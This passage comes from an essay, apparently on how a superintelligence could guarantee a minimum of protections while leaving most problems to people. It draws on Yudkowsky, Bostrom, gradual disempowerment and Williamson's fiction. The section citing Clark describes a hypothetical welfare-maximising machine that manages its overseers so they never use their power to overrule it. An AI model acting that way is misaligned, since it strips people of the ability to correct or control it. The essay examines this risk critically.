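He expects humanity to choose a bill of rights "ruling out deadly darknesses", which might bind all later generations. He also expects people to say afterwards that such rights should never have depended on a vote. But he doesn't trust himself to write them, because he guesses that at least three in ten would be wrong. If the mistakes were independent, a list of ten would be completely right only about 3 per cent of the time, and a list of four only 24 per cent.

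He gives the programmers a veto but does not let them steer the outcome. They could shut the machine down before its final launch, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

Yudkowsky's caution is a strong argument against a permanent list of rights but a weaker one against a temporary list. He estimates that up to seven of the ten rights would be correct, so leaving out all ten would also lose the correct ones. Someone in agony on the day the machine starts needs relief before humanity has finished deciding what it wants. A provisional list could protect that person, as long as people could correct it. Yudkowsky would probably reply that provisional rules tend to stay in place, and that the people who write them also decide how others may change them.

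AI companies have been more willing to write their principles down. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026. A much shorter 2023 version drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new one explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, because the company hopes that a model that understands reasons will cope better with new situations than one trained to follow rules. The constitution is voluntary and written for present-day models. A company could rewrite such a document whenever it liked, so it would be a weak basis for a guaranteed minimum.

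*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models either detailed principles or a single instruction to do roughly what is good for humanity. The single instruction worked surprisingly well, but detailed principles gave the researchers more control over particular kinds of behaviour. A superintelligence with a one-line constitution would have to decide for itself whether ageing or heartbreak was a problem it should solve, whereas a detailed constitution would let the drafters decide but would also include any mistakes they made.

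Asking the public doesn't remove the disagreement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a public deliberation in which two groups disagreed strongly about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. Supporters of a minimum need an answer to that question because they want to protect each person even when a large majority would gain from waiting.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that people should help to draft an AI constitution and keep revising it. The proposal draws on a legal dispute between originalists, who think a constitution's meaning is fixed when a country adopts it, and others who think its meaning should develop. The paper warns that a constitution that changes too easily stops doing its job, and asks who should look after it and who should have authority to change it.

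Those who can't take part also need protection. No procedure can ask a fawn what it wants, and people who want a constitution for superintelligence disagree about whether it should favour humans over other creatures. Yudkowsky would begin with living humans and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. Animals would then be protected only if humans chose to protect them, but that is true of any procedure that people run.

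Constitutions show what can happen when drafters try to put a rule beyond change. Germany's 1949 constitution bans any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. The United States Constitution banned any amendment that would let Congress end the slave trade before 1808. Both bans protected something the drafters thought essential, but only the German one protected something worth keeping. The American ban at least had an end date. A superintelligence could ask people to reconsider its list every 20 years and keep the existing protections in force until they agreed on replacements.

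## What happens when problems are connected

Suppose people agreed on a short list of evils and on who could change it. A superintelligence that kept strictly to the list might still end up solving problems that aren't on it, because problems cause one another and solutions have side effects.

### How one solution leads to another

Ending a disease may require the science that people wanted to discover for themselves. A superintelligence can keep its explanation private, but it has to hand over a drug, and a chemist could work out which protein the drug binds to. That might be half of what biologists had spent their careers trying to learn.

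Agony and war often grow out of personal and political problems. Two countries fight over a border their diplomats failed to settle, or a man starts drinking after his wife leaves him and is dying of it ten years later. A superintelligence could repair his liver as often as necessary, but to get him out of danger for good, it would have to deal with the drinking, and then perhaps with the loneliness behind it.

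Ending involuntary death would create new problems. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in a free election less than two years later. If he hadn't aged, he might still be in power. If a superintelligence kept such a ruler alive and left him in office, it would take away the one event his subjects could count on to end his rule. If it kept him alive but deposed him, it would be solving a political problem for them. If it refused to treat him, it would have to decide who is a tyrant and let those people die, which the guaranteed minimum forbids. Banning coercion would help, because a ruler without a secret police can't make anyone obey, but a popular president could still win elections for 500 years.

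Births would also cause problems. If nobody died, today's roughly 130 million births a year would double the world's population in about 63 years.

Many small rescues can also add up to control. Few people would object if a superintelligence caught a child falling from a window. But if everyone alive needed one rescue a year, it would make about 260 every second, and it would have to watch every window, road and kitchen. Parents who knew this might stop fitting window locks, and the number of rescues would rise. A machine would then be managing every danger people face, even though no single rescue took a decision away from anyone.

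### Eight problems in one valley

An invented example shows how far these links can reach. A valley has eight problems. Two of them, a fatal lung disease and a string of killings between two villages, are part of the guaranteed minimum. The superintelligence would like to leave the other six to people.

| Problem | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal lung disease | Minimum | How the disease damages the lungs |
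| Killings between the villages | Minimum | The quarrel over water |
| How the disease damages the lungs | Reserved | A conjecture about networks |
| The quarrel over water | Reserved | The lack of a trusted council, and the families' rift |
| A conjecture about networks | Reserved | Nothing else |
| The lack of a council that both villages trust | Reserved | Nothing else |
| A rift between the two leading families | Reserved | Nothing else |
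| An unfinished novel | Reserved | Nothing else |

If the superintelligence can end the disease and the killings directly, people keep all six reserved problems. If it must also solve the immediate causes, it takes over the question about the lungs and the quarrel over water, which leaves four. If it must then solve the causes behind those, it proves the conjecture, sets up the council and reconciles the families, which leaves only the novel. One more link would take that too, for example if the families fell out over who betrayed the valley in the last war and the novelist plans to reveal the answer in the final chapter.

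The valley has more links than most places, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how common it is. Whether the spread stops depends on k, the average number of other problems that must be solved to solve each one. If no two chains of causes meet, each item on the minimum adds an average of k problems in the first round, k² in the second, and so on. If k is below 1, these add up to k/(1 − k), which is one extra problem per item when k is 0.5 and nine when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the expected total is limited only by the number of problems there are.

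Cutting links therefore helps more than shortening the list. If k is 0.9, each item on the list pulls in nine other problems. Halving the list halves the number pulled in, but halving the links lowers k to 0.45, and each item then pulls in fewer than one. Nobody knows what k is for real problems, and it surely differs between diseases and wars.

### Mathematics that became a security problem

Some mathematical results became dangerous in 2026. Before that, open conjectures looked like the safest problems to leave to people, because waiting for a proof seldom hurts anyone.

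In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for the digital signatures that show a website is genuine. Its researchers developed the attack with Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models. HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack. Nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found. The model found one, and developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

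The attack harmed nobody, since HAWK was only a candidate. A second result made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still far from practical, and it covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. But Anthropic also asked how researchers should react if a model broke a system that people use.

Less than five months later, the question became practical when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself "and have always existed". The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic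 say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery is new and valid.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies haven't broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The US government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods. Mathematicians had spent the autumn asking AI companies to release results promptly, with readable proofs. Both requests are reasonable, but a company can't meet both for the same theorem.

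A superintelligence that wanted to leave a conjecture to people could usually avoid looking for a proof. That is a poor policy when the security of bank accounts and medical records depends on the conjecture, because any weakness exists whether or not anyone has found it, and somebody else may find it first. The joint statement makes the same point, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". The superintelligence would have to look at least far enough to learn which problems were safe to reserve, and by then it might already have solved some of them. It also couldn't safely warn mathematicians away from a dangerous area, because attackers would learn from the warning where to look.

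Replacing the encryption avoids most of this. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison on 29 July, argued that AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time, because the internet is already moving to new algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once nothing depends on the old mathematics, its weaknesses become harmless and a superintelligence can leave the problem for people to solve. The exception is old messages that spies have already recorded, which no later change can protect.

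### When safety needs surveillance

Some discoveries might have no such remedy. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. People were lucky that physics turned out not to allow one.

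Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

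Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easily made weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. Today that would be more than 8,200 people, and police would have to stop every one of them. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the feeds, and human officers would check anything that looked suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total. The world would also need an authority over states, because one country that refused to watch its citizens could endanger all the others.

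He doesn't recommend this overall. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. He also grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that people might never get rid of a bad world government.

A guaranteed minimum that includes preventing catastrophe has the same difficulty. A superintelligence may be able to prevent catastrophe with little interference if the urn holds no black ball, but if it does hold one, that task alone could justify watching everybody all the time. How much the superintelligence can leave to people therefore depends partly on facts about physics and biology that nobody has discovered yet.

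Scientific research would suffer most. Bostrom pictures strings between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. A student with a harmless question about viruses may bring a weapon closer without knowing it, and warning her is awkward. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and trying to persuade his colleagues not to publish. They won't stop unless he gives them a reason, but doing so would reveal the secret. A superintelligence that closed one line of virus research would have the same problem.

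Unlike governments, a superintelligence could watch people without letting any official see what it saw, and it could build defences against a weapon before anyone developed it. Bostrom favours developing protective technologies first but warns that some weapons may have no adequate defence. The superintelligence would have to guard against those by continuing to watch people or by keeping them away from the research.

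### Losing influence a little at a time

People might also lose control slowly, without any machine trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could happen in the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the US economy's output, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI did the work, generated the taxes and staffed the police, every government could ignore its citizens in the same way.

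When problems are connected, losses in one system cause losses in the others. A company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to influence laws and public opinion in ways that make it easier to replace more workers. Using one system to repair another can also move the problem instead of solving it. If machines take most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, people can still eat, but they depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of keeping the economy aligned with human interests onto the state.

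A guaranteed minimum could shift the burden again, from the state to the superintelligence. Farmers, nurses and police officers have some power because other people need them, and a machine that supplied food, medicine and protection would remove much of that need. Preventing violence can also reduce people's political power. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a state whose AI could stop unrest before it began would be very safe, but protest and revolution would no longer limit its power. A superintelligence that blocked every uprising would protect bad governments along with good ones. To avoid that, it would have to take on another political problem, guaranteeing fair elections and peaceful protest.

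The paper argues from incentives and historical examples and doesn't measure how fast any of this would happen. Much of its argument depends on firms and states that keep people in charge losing to competitors that don't. A superintelligence with no rivals could relieve that pressure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption isn't a problem here, because the superintelligence already exists. The worry about dependence remains even without competition, because people who rely on one machine far more than on one another have nothing to bargain with.

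### Guarding men from harm

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* shows an extreme form of this dependence. In the original 1947 printing in Astounding Science Fiction, Underhill, who sells clumsy household robots, finds a shop full of sleek new humanoids. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them tells him that they have already eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. That evening he mends a kitchen screen door with a hammer and nails, and he is whistling by the time he finishes.

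The humanoids stop that sort of pleasure. They forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. They also lobotomise people who resist, according to Tangent Online's *Dimension X — "With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson*.

Unlike the motto, a guaranteed minimum doesn't cover every kind of harm, and it doesn't ban hammers. But a machine that had to remove every possible cause of death would still eventually take the hammer away, because a nail can scratch a hand and the scratch can turn septic. To let Underhill keep his hammer, the machine must either tolerate small risks or treat the infection and ignore the nail.

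Williamson's humanoids take an order too literally, but *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a machine with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could reach much the same state. It would never destroy people, because without them there would be no welfare, but it might manage them so that they never used their power to overrule it. They would still formally hold that power, but it would have no effect. A goal that adds up everyone's welfare does little to prevent this, because a loss to a few overseers barely changes a total for eight billion people.

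Clark says the argument applies only to a machine that sees no value in correction, because one that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to listen to them. Clark also says it fails if living under an unaccountable power in itself makes everybody worse off, as people who object to domination believe. A restrained superintelligence already cares whether people run their own lives, including whether they work on their own conjectures and novels. For Clark's argument not to apply, it would also have to care about their power to overrule it.

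### Supplying the cure without the theory

In the valley, the superintelligence could release a drug for the lung disease without explaining how it works. Biologists and mathematicians could then keep working on their own question and conjecture, so people would have three reserved problems left instead of one. Doctors can use a drug without that explanation, as they did with aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed how it works in 1971.

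The drawback is that patients have to trust a drug nobody can explain. If it fails in one patient, her doctors won't know why, and they will have to ask the superintelligence for another. The more often they ask, the less medicine they practise themselves. The drug also gives biologists a clue, which slightly changes the question left for them to answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI are doing something similar with encryption by urging everyone to adopt the new standards without publishing what is wrong with the old ones. Outsiders can't check the undisclosed weaknesses, but they can examine the replacements, which cryptographers have spent years publicly trying to break. According to the joint statement, systems earn trust by surviving such attempts. A cipher that a superintelligence designed overnight would have no such record, so people would have to trust the superintelligence or spend years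 testing the cipher.

### Stepping in at the last moment

The superintelligence could also leave the quarrel over water alone and stop each attack as it happened, perhaps by jamming a gun or holding a man's arm for a few seconds. It would then be up to people to settle the quarrel, mend the rift between the families and create a council for the valley. Together with the unexplained drug, this approach would leave all six reserved problems to people.

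Each late intervention is less intrusive than an imposed settlement, but the superintelligence has to intervene far more often. If the villagers attempt three killings a month and need ten years to make peace, it must step in 360 times instead of once. It must also watch both villages throughout. Even if each intervention had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, there would be a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the 360 failed and somebody died.

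If the superintelligence only stopped the attacks, the villagers would still live beside people who wanted to kill them. They might also take longer than ten years to settle their feud, because a feud is easier to continue when nobody can die in it. Even so, this seems better than imposing a settlement, since the villagers would have no particular reason to keep to terms they never agreed to.

Because even one catastrophe would be too many, the superintelligence should step in before the last moment, but only narrowly. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that synthesis machines wouldn't have to be available to everyone. Biologists would still choose their own questions and run their own experiments, but they would lose some privacy and the freedom to make DNA at home. The arrangement would also protect people only from dangers that somebody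 had foreseen.

### Limiting the total

Neither method stops small interventions from adding up. A cap on their number could limit this, but a superintelligence allowed a million a year would have to let the next victim die once it reached the limit. A cap would also encourage the wrong kind of help, because the superintelligence would rather impose one settlement on the valley than use 360 interventions to stop attacks, even though the settlement leaves people far less to decide for themselves.

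Yudkowsky's 2004 rule about preventing and steering suggests that an act is better measured by its influence, meaning how much it narrows the future. By this measure, jamming a gun 360 times could count for less than permanently deciding how two villages will share their water. Billions of tiny rescues would still add up to a large total, as they should.

A cap on the superintelligence's influence would leave some people unprotected once it reached the cap. Exempting agony, involuntary death, catastrophe and coercion would fix that, but then the cap wouldn't limit its work on the other problems it has to solve to prevent these four. A better rule would require the superintelligence to keep its guarantees in whichever way takes the least influence, and to publish the total influence it has used so people can see it growing. The weakness of this rule is that influence has no agreed unit, and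 the superintelligence would be measuring its own.

The rule still gives clear answers in some cases. With a dictator like Franco, the superintelligence would treat his illnesses, stop his police from torturing anyone, and leave it to Spaniards to remove him from power.
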